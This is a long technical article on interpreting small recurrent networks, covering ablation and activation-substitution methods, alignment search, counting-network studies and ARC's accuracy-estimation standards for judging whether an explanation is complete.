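The smaller parts of the matrix corrected errors. After a sudden change of speed, the full network's estimate of its location was briefly wrong, but the next step corrected it. When Hawes and Nolan cut the matrix to its two largest parts just before that step, the error remained. Someone who tested only the training speeds could have dismissed most of the matrix as fine detail, because much of its effect is on inputs that such a test leaves out.

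### How removal creates false roles

A large drop in performance doesn't prove that the missing part had a specific job. Hawes and Nolan showed this by increasing all the recurrent weights by 10%, which removes nothing. The reward fell to 12.8%, and the activity moved far from its usual path. But when they held the sixth component at its average, the activity stayed on that path and each neuron within its usual range. This makes it much more likely that the loss of reward came from the missing component.

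A neuron can even look essential when it carries no information. Suppose a network with constant terms has a neuron that is always at 5, and other neurons have learned to subtract it. Zeroing it would shift all of them and could ruin the network's accuracy. Mean ablation would change nothing, because the mean is 5. (AlgZoo's ReLU networks can't have such a neuron, because without constant terms every activation scales with the input.)

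In M(16,10), zero can be a misleading value for a removed neuron instead of a neutral one. After the inputs 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7, the idealised neuron 7 holds 0.4, the maximum minus the newest number. Setting it to zero puts neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 in exactly the state they would have reached after 0.4, 1.1 and 1.1. If the next number is 0.5, neuron 1 then becomes 0.6 instead of 0.2. This is spoofing, because the later neurons receive the signal they would get if the last number had been 1.1. Some of the resulting errors would come from that false signal, not from the loss of neuron 7's information.

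Replacing activations with their mean has a similar weakness when several neurons work together. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which two neurons' activations always lie on a circle. Their joint mean is the centre, a state no input produces. Keane's spiral in M(16,10) might cause the same problem, because the average over many positions may not represent any position.

Resampling avoids unrealistic values for single neurons but can still produce unrealistic combinations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that mixing the coordinates of natural states will eventually produce an unnatural one unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the neurons. The final states of the two-neuron network lie on two lines because only one neuron is on at a time. Resampling neuron 1 turns both neurons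 on in a quarter of cases, and the network answers half of those incorrectly.

Grant and colleagues call an off-distribution state harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, as when we add the same amount to both neurons of the two-neuron network after the first step. The state is dangerous if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. The network may then behave as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how it normally works.

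## Substituting activations from one run into another

In activation substitution, the researcher copies an activation from a deliberately chosen run into another run, predicts how the answer should change, and checks the prediction. Resampling instead uses an activation from a random run, and the researcher checks whether the network performs worse. Substitution tests whether the network uses a variable in the way a proposed algorithm does, which removing neurons can't show.

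### Predicting the effect of a swap

The test requires an algorithm with explicit variables and two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher first works out what the algorithm would output for the base input if one of its variables had the value it takes on the source input. The researcher then runs the network on both inputs. At the chosen step, they copy the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds that variable, taking it from the source run and putting it into the base run, and let the base run finish. The substitution succeeds if the network's output matches the output worked out from the algorithm.

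Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of substitutions that succeed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all substitutions affect the network and the algorithm in the same way, though more than one algorithm can get a perfect score on the same network.

The algorithm for the two-neuron example network has one variable, the first number, and compares it with the second. Suppose the base run starts with −1 and the source run with 0.5. After the first step, their hidden states are (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). The table shows what happens when we copy different parts of the source state into the base run. The last column gives the IIA when all the numbers are independent Gaussian draws:

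| Copied from the source | New state | Acts like a first number of | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1) | −1 | 67% |
| Neuron 0 | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 83% |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 83% |
| Both neurons | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 100% |

Copying both neurons, which make up the whole state, transfers the first number exactly. This would work in any recurrent network, because the state is all it carries forward from earlier steps, so a perfect score here isn't evidence for a particular algorithm.

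Copying neuron 0 alone gives (0.5, 1), an off-distribution state in which both neurons are on. The next step uses only the difference between them, so the network behaves as if the first number had been −0.5, which is not the value in either run. Someone who expected neuron 0 to hold the first number would see the swap change the answer on some inputs and give the wrong result on others.

The first row shows why an IIA needs a baseline. Copying nothing scores 67% because in two thirds of substitutions the second number is larger than both first numbers or smaller than both, so the answer shouldn't change. In the remaining third, where the answer should change, copying nothing scores 0%. Copying one neuron scores only 50% there, so its overall IIA of 83% is much less impressive than it sounds.

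A substitution can also test a prediction about another neuron's value instead of the final answer. ARC's idealised formulas for M(16,10) imply that copying neurons 2 and 4 from another run transfers that run's maximum. If that maximum is 1.1 and the next number is 0.7, neuron 7 should then hold 0.4, whatever the base run's maximum was. The final answer would be a less direct test, because other neurons would still hold information about the base run's maximum.

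### Rotating the hidden state first

A low score for single neurons doesn't mean that the network lacks the variable. In the two-neuron network, the first number is the difference between the neurons, so neither holds it alone. We can make the difference and the sum into coordinates of their own:

u = (h0 − h1) / √2

v = (h0 + h1) / √2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. In the base run, u is −1/√2 and v is 1/√2. In the source run, both are 0.5/√2. If we copy only u and convert back to neurons, the state is (0.75, 0.25). The difference is now 0.5, so the network behaves exactly as if the first number had been 0.5, and the IIA is 100%.

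Copying only v scores 67%, no better than copying nothing, because the network ignores the sum.

Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation automatically. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method. The altered state is

h_new = Rᵀ [(I − S) R h_base + S R h_source]

where R rotates the hidden state and Rᵀ rotates it back. S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to copy from the source and a 0 for each one to keep. If R leaves the state unrotated, this is an ordinary swap of neurons.

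The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts only R, to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's predictions. The researcher has to choose how many coordinates to copy, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number too.

The rotation can greatly increase IIA. Geiger and colleagues trained a feedforward network to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs contained equal objects or both contained unequal ones. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. The best groups of neurons found by brute-force search gave an IIA of 60%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, while the best rotation gave 100%.

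They also found a case where a perfect score was misleading. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second had an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split this variable's coordinates into two parts, one for each word, and swapping one word's part alone had an IIA of 97 to 98%, so the model was storing the two words rather than the relation between them. The same test on the pairs of objects scored about 51%, so that network did seem to store whether the objects were equal rather than the objects themselves.

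### Counting up and down

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) applied the method to recurrent networks that count. Each network reads a start token, between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, and a trigger token. It then has to produce the same number of response tokens as demonstration tokens, followed by an end token. The training data has no labels giving the number of demonstration tokens in a sequence.

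The task has two main variants. The Multi-Object task has three kinds of demonstration token and a separate response token. The Same-Object task uses the same token for demonstration and response, so the network has to use the trigger to tell the two phases apart. For each variant, Grant, Goodman and McClelland trained five GRUs and five LSTMs, mostly with 128 neurons, to more than 99% accuracy. They left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to check that the networks could generalise.

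They compared the networks with two programs. The Up-Down program has one number, Count, which goes up by 1 with each demonstration token and down by 1 with each response, and it stops when Count returns to zero. The Up-Up program has two numbers, Demo Count and Resp Count, which only go up, and it stops when they are equal. Both programs also have a Phase variable that records whether the trigger has arrived.

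The programs always give the same output on ordinary sequences, but their outputs can differ after a substitution. Suppose the base run has read one demonstration token and the trigger, and has produced one response, while the source run has read three demonstration tokens. If we copy Count from the source, the Up-Down program produces three more responses. If we copy Demo Count, the Up-Up program produces only two more, because it has already counted one response.

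Grant, Goodman and McClelland found two neurons in a 20-neuron LSTM whose activations closely followed Count, but most of the information the network needed was outside them. Substituting both neurons gave an IIA of only 39.9%, and the failures had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. Substituting a single direction that mixed all the neurons gave an IIA of 82.6% for Count in an LSTM of the same size.

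For the main networks, they trained a separate rotation for each variable on 10,000 substitutions and tested it on new ones. The base and source runs could be in different phases, so a high score for Count required the network to represent it in the same way while counting up and counting down. A substitution succeeded only if every later response token and the end token were right. The average scores were:

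| Network and task | Count | Phase (Up-Down) | Demo Count | Resp Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Multi-Object | 95% | 94% | 48% | 42% |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | 99% | 99% | 54% | 54% |
| GRU, Same-Object | 37% | 37% | 25% | 40% |
| LSTM, Same-Object | 96% | 95% | 86% | 80% |

In the Multi-Object task, the Up-Down program is clearly a better match than Up-Up, because the scores for Demo Count and Resp Count are low. The high score for Count isn't enough to show this, because a network that followed Up-Up could also produce it. If such a network stored Demo Count and Resp Count at the same scale along two perpendicular directions, a rotation of 45 degrees would give a coordinate proportional to their difference, which is Count. Swapping that coordinate would then transfer Count perfectly.

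The match with Up-Down isn't exact either. In a 128-neuron GRU, IIA fell gradually as the counts got larger and as the difference between the base and source counts grew. A program with a whole-number variable would handle all these substitutions equally well. Grant, Goodman and McClelland call the networks' variables "graded" for this reason, and note that people show similar effects when they work with numbers. IIA may fall this way because small counts are more common in training, since a network has to pass through them to reach large ones. Small counts were also more common in the substitutions used to find the rotation.

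Wider GRUs also tended to have higher IIA, even though many narrower ones could do the task. Grant, Goodman and McClelland suggest that two variables are more likely to lie at right angles in a state with more dimensions. If so, a tiny network could have the variables but get a low IIA because they overlap.

They also trained small transformers on the task. In these models, even swapping the whole hidden state at one position is informative. The swap left the original answer unchanged 96% of the time, because the transformers recompute the count from all earlier tokens at each step instead of carrying it forward.

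### When two programs both fit

The low scores for the Same-Object GRUs needed an explanation, because these networks do the task almost perfectly. So Grant, Goodman and McClelland replaced the rotation with a broader class of invertible linear maps, which can also stretch and skew the hidden state. Unlike a rotation, these maps can separate two variables whose directions aren't perpendicular.

With these maps, IIA in the Same-Object GRUs rose above 95% for both programs. It was 99% for Count and Phase, 97% for Demo Count and 98% for Resp Count. In the Multi-Object GRUs, the scores for Demo Count and Resp Count rose from less than 50% to 92%. A high score therefore no longer identified a single algorithm. Some of the earlier evidence against Up-Up depended on allowing only rotations.

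Grant, Goodman and McClelland point out that Count equals Demo Count minus Resp Count, so a linear map can compute it from the two Up-Up counts. This is how a network that stores both Up-Up counts can pass the test for Count. A network can pass the tests for Demo Count and Resp Count only if its hidden state contains more than Count and Phase. For example, Count is 2 both after three demonstrations and one response and after four demonstrations and two responses, but Demo Count is different. A high score for Demo Count therefore suggests that the hidden state retains some history that the Up-Down program discards.

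A plot of one Same-Object GRU's principal components didn't look much like either program. The hidden state moved along a line during the demonstration phase. At the trigger, it jumped to the start of a parallel line and moved along it in the same direction, at a speed that depended on the number of demonstrations.

This partly inspired a third program, Increment-Up. Its main variable, Progress, goes up by 1 with each demonstration token and resets to zero at the trigger. Each response then adds 20 divided by the number of demonstrations, and the program stops when Progress reaches 20. After five demonstrations, for example, each response adds 4, so the program stops after five responses.

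With linear maps, Increment-Up reached an IIA of only 72.2% in a Multi-Object GRU and 89.4% in a Same-Object GRU. This is reassuring because it shows that linear maps can't make every program fit. But the program based on the plot of the Same-Object GRU scored lower than two programs that resembled the plot less. We can't tell from the scores whether the plot was a poor guide to the mechanism or IIA was a poor guide to the best description.

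Grant, Goodman and McClelland conclude that a linear map can recover Count and Phase variables from the hidden states of the Same-Object GRUs, and that changing these variables controls the networks' behaviour predictably. They don't say that these GRUs have separate Count and Phase variables in the way the Multi-Object networks do. The result is useful, but weaker than the claim that the networks run the Up-Down program.

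### Maps that can fit almost anything

If linear maps can fit two programs, more flexible maps can fit many more. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that when the map only has to be invertible, almost any network can reach perfect IIA for any algorithm that does the same task.

The theorem makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer. Every possible output must be reachable from some state of every layer. The order of the algorithm's steps must be compatible with the order of the network's layers. The network must also be able to do the task.

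The result is less surprising if you think of the map as a huge lookup table. Each input has its own hidden state, so the coordinates can contain enough information to identify both the base and the source input. The map can then convert each mixture of coordinates into a hidden state that happens to produce the answer the algorithm predicts. In that case the map implements the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the hidden state into an output.

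Tiny ReLU networks can violate the second assumption because they discard information. The final state of the two-neuron network preserves only the difference between its inputs, so no map can recover the inputs. But this rules out only algorithms that need the lost information.

In practice, flexible maps gave high IIA even on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on pairs of objects, using a small invertible neural network as the map. IIA was over 80% on a network with random weights. They then tested language models on naming the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. IIA reached 100% on untrained models. These models hadn't learned an algorithm for the task, so the score must have come from the map.

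One response is to restrict the map to rotations or linear functions, but this assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks that don't. The researchers trained GRUs to repeat a sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30. GRUs with 48 and 64 neurons repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly. Yet when they looked for a separate set of rotated coordinates for each position in the sequence, the IIA was 0%. The same search gave an IIA of 91% in GRUs with 512 neurons and 100% in those with 1,024.

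The small GRUs' gate activations suggested why. The gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so tokens at different positions entered the hidden state at different scales but along the same directions. To replace a token, the researchers subtracted a learned vector for the old token and added one for the new token, both multiplied by a scale that depended on the position. This produced the right sequence 83% of the time with 48 neurons and 87% with 64.

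The search for rotations succeeded on other GRUs of this size that produced their output differently, so its failure here wasn't just a weakness of the method on small networks. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would have wrongly concluded that the network had no variable for each token. The map that worked was nonlinear but still far more restricted than an arbitrary function. Its form came from evidence about the gates, which is a better reason for choosing a map than the score it achieves.

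Another response is to test the map on new data. The type of new data matters. The flexible maps of Sutter, Minder and colleagues passed ordinary tests on unseen inputs but failed when the test sentences contained only names absent from the map's training data. The equivalent in the counting task would be to train the map on some counts and test it on others. A map that captures a real counting variable should work on both.

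A third response is to run the same search on an untrained network, as Geiger and colleagues did for their rotations. In small random networks, IIA stayed at chance (50%), and it rose only when the hidden state was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Rotations in a tiny network are therefore fairly safe from this problem, unlike the flexible maps. The comparison takes little compute and would make any reported IIA much easier to interpret.

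### Spurious routes to a high score

A high IIA can be misleading even if the map is linear. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine adding to a language model a neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

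Suppose the neuron's activation, a, is 1 in the source run and −1 in the base run, and the position along the verb direction, b, is 0 in both. A rotation of 45 degrees gives the coordinates (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If we copy the first coordinate from the source run into the base run and rotate back, a becomes 0 and b becomes 1. If we swap the two runs, b becomes −1. The subject's gender now seems to control the verb's number, but this connection comes from the rotation and doesn't exist in the model.

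Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to find real examples in language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching an algorithm under substitution is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

A parasite feature should be easier to detect in a tiny network, because we can read from the weights which directions affect later steps. In the example above, we could set a to the same value in both runs. This wouldn't change the model's normal behaviour, but the swap would stop working, which would reveal the parasite feature. The swap of u in the two-neuron network passes this kind of check, because the difference between the neurons both stores the first number and determines the next state.

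A related problem is that swaps can create off-distribution states. Grant, Han and colleagues' proof about mixing coordinates applies to swaps as well as resampling. They also measured the altered states from three common methods, including distributed alignment search, and found that all three produced states noticeably different from natural ones. This difference alone doesn't make the results wrong, since some off-distribution states are harmless.

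The researchers illustrate a dangerous case with three ReLU neurons whose activations add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. Ordinary class-A inputs turn on the first neuron or the second, but never the third. The researchers shift a class-B state by the average difference between the two classes. The score becomes positive, as expected, but for one of the two class-B inputs, only the third neuron is on. For that input, the intervention produces the predicted result without using the normal mechanism for class A.

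For ReLU networks, Grant, Han and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are on after a swap. If no ordinary input turns on the same combination, the swap's success needs a separate explanation. The state (0.75, 0.25) in the two-neuron network fails this check because both neurons are on, and only the weights show that it is harmless.

They also tried to keep altered states closer to natural ones by adding a penalty to the search. The penalty pulls each altered state towards the average of the natural states that have the intended variable values. After a swap that should give the two-neuron network a first number of 0.5, that average would be (0.5, 0). In an experiment with artificial data, using the penalty on its own to find the map cut the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also worked better on groups of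 inputs that the search hadn't used. They caution that smaller differences reduce the risk of activating an abnormal pathway but don't eliminate it.

### Swapping states between two networks

Researchers can also use substitution to compare two networks without first proposing an algorithm. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) learns one rotation for each network, then copies some of the rotated coordinates from a run of one network into a run of the other. The two networks store the copied information in an interchangeable form if the receiving network behaves as though it had computed that information itself, and if the swaps work in both directions and within each network.

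An older method, model stitching, learns a one-way map from the states of one network to those of another. According to Grant, such a map can rely on information that the first network stores but does not use, and researchers have successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks. Model Alignment Search can be restricted to information that affects behaviour in both networks. It also needs only one matrix per network, whereas stitching needs a map for each pair.

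Grant tried the method on GRUs and LSTMs trained on several counting tasks. These included the Multi-Object and Same-Object tasks, one where the number of responses is the count modulo 4, and one where it is the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Grant found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task, even though every task requires counting the same kind of sequence.

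The method would suit AlgZoo, which has six networks of M(16,10)'s shape. If their states turned out to be interchangeable, an explanation of one network would be more likely to apply to the others. Researchers would still need to work out the algorithm, because a substitution can succeed without anyone knowing how either network uses the information.

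## Testing whether an explanation is complete

An algorithm can pass a substitution test without accounting for the network's mistakes. ARC's standard for a complete explanation is a mechanistic estimate, which must come close to the network's measured accuracy and therefore has to account for those mistakes.

### Deducing accuracy instead of measuring it

Since M(16,10) has ten possible answers, one mechanistic estimate of its accuracy is 10%, although ARC calls this estimate very crude. An estimate of 95%, based on the network getting 95 of 100 random sequences right, is much closer but isn't mechanistic, because it assumes that untested sequences are like the tested ones.

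ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 post by one of its researchers, gives a working rule that you should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour you have seen. The rule also applies to parts of a network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 sample inputs, you still have to derive the correlation from the weights before you can use it. By this rule, Keane's cosines and the formula fitted to four neurons of M(16,10) are observations that still need a derivation.

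The rule can lead to strange estimates. Suppose a network turns 30 bits into a single number, and the best available estimate of its average output, based on its structure, is 0. You run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2^30, or about one in ten million, because the runs change the estimate for only those 100 inputs and leave the rest at 0. ARC's defence is that a network that always outputs 1 must have some structure that makes it do so, and that the bad estimate shows the explanation has left that structure out.

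### Squared error compared with sampling

ARC's practical test is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For M(16,10), each random sequence gives a right or wrong answer, so N sequences measure the accuracy with a standard error of

√(0.953 × 0.047 / N)

With 10,000 sequences, this is 0.0021, or about 0.2 percentage points. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the whole sample takes about 29 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. To match sampling, an explanation has to give the accuracy to within about 0.2 points using no more computation.

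This baseline is demanding, but it shows how little some explanations contribute. For example, the explanation "it finds the second-largest number" implies an accuracy of 100%, which is 4.7 points too high. Testing the network on about 20 random sequences would give an equally good estimate on average.

A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC recommends adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy copies. Retraining the network from different random seeds is a better test but takes more compute.

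Someone could also cheat by measuring the accuracy and writing "95.3%" into the explanation. ARC prevents this in its formal version of the test by choosing a question about the network at random. For M(16,10), the question could be how accurate the network is when the first number has a particular value. The explanation can't be much larger than the network, so it has no room to list every answer.

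*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024), an early attempt, shows why the noisy copies matter. Wu studied a small transformer that reads ten different whole numbers from 1 to 64 and gives a probability for each possible maximum. He tracked how each quantity inside the network varies across inputs by storing ten averages, one for the lowest tenth of its values, one for the next tenth, and so on. The method treats many of these quantities as independent when it combines them.

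For the original network, Wu estimated an average probability of 0.99992 for the right answer, and the true figure was 0.99990. That network was so close to perfect that even a flawed explanation could estimate its accuracy well. On 100 noisy copies, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Sampling 400 random inputs would give a standard error of at most 2.5 points, so it would do at least as well in far less than the three seconds Wu's method took.

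### Counting coincidences

ARC's stricter test is surprise accounting, which measures coincidences in bits. A check that had a 1 in 2^k chance of coming out as it did adds k bits to the total. The total includes the coincidences noted in the explanation and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC counts an explanation as a full understanding if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

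The reasoning is that training can produce only a limited number of coincidences. If an explanation relies on more than that, some of them probably have a common cause that the explanation leaves out.

For M(2,2), ARC's sum is:

| Part of the explanation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the neurons | 0 |
| Signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
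| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one neuron on | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients, to one part in 2^11, in each of the two regions with both neurons on | 22 |
| Surprise left in the measured accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

Rescaling adds nothing to the total because it works for any weights. The 4 bits seem avoidable, since the signs and sizes of the weights already determine which coefficient is larger in those regions. Dropping them would reduce the total to 36, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

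Leaving out the near-equality check wouldn't lower the total, because the coincidence would still be counted elsewhere. Without the check, you would expect far more errors than one in 13,000, so the measured accuracy would add roughly 22 bits of surprise.

ARC says 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training did, but this is a judgement, because ARC has no separate measurement of that optimisation. The only firm limit is the size of the weights. At 32 bits each, they take up 320 bits in M(2,2) and 13,824 bits in M(16,10). The limit for M(16,10) almost certainly rules out a region-by-region explanation.

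### Where the three networks stand

The explanation of M(2,2) passes both tests. The explanation of M(4,3) roughly passes both, though ARC is less sure about the second. The explanation of M(16,10) fails both, because no one has used the partial account of its neurons to produce a competitive estimate of the model's accuracy.

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made M(16,10) a public challenge. The task is to design a method that estimates the network's accuracy as well as sampling does, using the same amount of computation. ARC said that doing this for most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be "a major research breakthrough", and that passing the surprise accounting test would be even harder. ARC's blog had announced no solution by 28 September 2026.

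ARC's main published progress in 2026 was on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feedforward networks with random weights and estimates each network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through it.

Their method, cumulant propagation, carries summary statistics from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are the neurons' average activations, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the activations are from a Gaussian distribution. Tracking more orders improves the estimate but takes more computation.

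The same idea works on the two-neuron example network. After the first step, each neuron has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The second step subtracts one neuron from the other and adds or subtracts a new number with a variance of 1. If we treat the neurons as independent, the total variance is 0.34 + 0.34 + 1 = 1.68. After ReLU, a Gaussian with mean zero has an average of 0.40 times its original standard deviation, so we get 0.52 for each neuron's final average.

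The true value is 0.56. One neuron is always off when the other is on, so they aren't independent, and their covariance is −0.16. Because one is subtracted from the other, this adds 0.32 to the variance, which brings the total to 2 and the estimate to 0.56. The first estimate is about as accurate as one from 310 random samples. The second is exact, but only because the sum before ReLU happens to be Gaussian. This is usually false in larger networks, which is why the method needs higher orders.

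Wilson Wu and colleagues beat sampling on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude and in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, though they think it can be extended.

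M(16,10) is a poor fit for this method because it is narrow, deep and trained. Wilson Wu and colleagues conjecture that the relative squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order tracked. With four layers of 256 neurons and K = 4, (L/n)^K is 6 × 10⁻⁸. For M(16,10), counting its ten steps as layers, it is 0.15. The conjecture doesn't cover recurrent networks, but the comparison suggests that tracking a few more orders wouldn't solve the problem.

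M(16,10) also uses the same weights at every step. ARC expects this to make even random recurrent networks much harder than random feedforward ones, because reusing weights can create structure that would otherwise be very unlikely. Training adds more structure. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the project to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and the step to trained networks will be much more difficult. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, as of June 2026 ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate.

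A contest that year also revealed a weakness in the first test. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to improve on ARC's estimates for random networks and offered at least $100,000 in prizes. The rules, published by the contest's host, AIcrowd, allowed any method, including sampling. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the contestant skye_nygaard (2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. The entry used the same set of carefully spaced inputs for every network.

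Such a method can beat sampling without identifying anything specific to the network. Low error for a given amount of computation is therefore evidence of an explanation only if the method is also mechanistic, a requirement ARC hasn't formally defined.

### Proving a lower limit on accuracy

A related approach replaces the estimate with a proof. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) asks people to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number b, and measures their understanding of the network by how short the proof is. *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability* states the goal as finding the shortest proof for a given b, or the highest b for a given proof length.

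The proof has two parts. The first shows that a calculation gives a valid lower limit for any weights. The second records each step of running that calculation on the trained weights. The second part makes up nearly all of the proof, so a proof's length is roughly the amount of computation needed to check it.

The test case was a small transformer that reads four whole numbers and outputs the largest. The simplest way to prove its accuracy is to run it on every possible sequence, which gives exactly 99.73%. If there are 64 possible numbers, this takes 64^4 runs, or about 16.8 million.

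A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism: it attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. If the network correctly outputs the maximum when the other positions all hold x, and also when they all hold y, then its output must also be correct for any mixture of x and y, because attention takes a weighted average. This step requires some care in handling positions. The proof then only has to check each combination of a maximum, a last number and one other number, which is about 64^3 = 262,144 cases.

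Even shorter proofs are possible, but they often give much weaker guarantees. To save computation, they replace exact values with worst-case ones, and the errors multiply. For example, one step used the largest difference between two entries in the same row of a product of several matrices. The exact value was about 1.8, but working through the matrices one at a time gave an upper limit of about 97. With a limit that loose, the proof can't rule out many mistakes that the network never makes.

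Gabriel Wu's mechanistic estimates overstated the accuracy, which a proof can't do. But a proof has to assume that errors combine in the worst possible way, so it may understate the accuracy. A mechanistic estimate can treat the errors as independent, so they partly cancel, but that assumption may be false. For M(2,2), the analysis of six regions avoids both problems by proving the exact error rate in a few lines.

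Compact proofs would also be hard to apply to M(16,10). Topos Institute lists exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem, and ten recurrent steps behave much like ten layers. If a proof allowed for the largest possible effect of every small weight at every step, the accuracy it guaranteed would probably be too low to be useful.

### Objections to ARC's standard

The most obvious complaint is that an accuracy estimate isn't what most people mean by understanding. An algorithm could calculate the network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights without anyone learning what neuron 6 does. ARC partly concedes this, describing its approach as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

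ARC replies that some important uses need only the number. Its example is a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions are all true, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10^18 runs to estimate the combined probability. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total. This is a good reason to want mechanistic estimates of rare failures, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants a readable algorithm.

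An account can also get the average right for the wrong reason. A claim that M(2,2) fails at random on one pair in 13,000 gives the correct error rate but leaves out that all the failures are on pairs of nearly equal numbers. Asking for the accuracy on such pairs would expose the mistake. ARC's random questions can expose mistakes like this if they are varied enough.

Other researchers object that partial explanations are more useful than pursuing complete ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, but now concentrates more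 on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

For that kind of work, an explanation of one behaviour may be enough, even if it doesn't account for the model's average loss. The formulas for five neurons of M(16,10) give testable predictions, even though they don't give the model's accuracy. ARC's standard only rules out presenting partial explanations like these as complete.

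It may also be impossible to meet the standard for large networks. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano says ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon was, which Christiano puts at less than 50-50.

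Cryptography gives a reason to doubt the second bet. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing more than its inputs and outputs do to anyone with realistic computing power. Reverse-engineering a finished network whose weights were scrambled this way would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record structure as it forms.

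This worst case doesn't show that M(16,10) is impossible to reverse-engineer, since nobody deliberately scrambled its weights. But it suggests that researchers may be making the problem harder than necessary by studying only the final weights. Small networks take little compute to retrain, so researchers could easily save the weights throughout training.

### Several explanations for one network

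A complete explanation may not be the only one. In the two-neuron example network, holding either neuron's final activation at 0.001 barely reduces accuracy. A search for the smallest group of final activations that preserves accuracy could therefore return either neuron, although the intact network uses both.

This is a general problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one high-level algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms. This is true whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network or start with a circuit and interpret it. The flexible maps discussed earlier are an extreme case of this.

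How much this matters depends on the claim. If two explanations give equally good estimates of a network's accuracy, ARC can use either. But someone who says the network follows one particular algorithm has to find a test that rival explanations fail.

Sun and Toneva suggest asking the narrower question of whether two networks share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what it is. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then count how often a network's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is close to 1 if this happens about half the time, which means the two networks are hard to tell apart, and 0 if it always happens.

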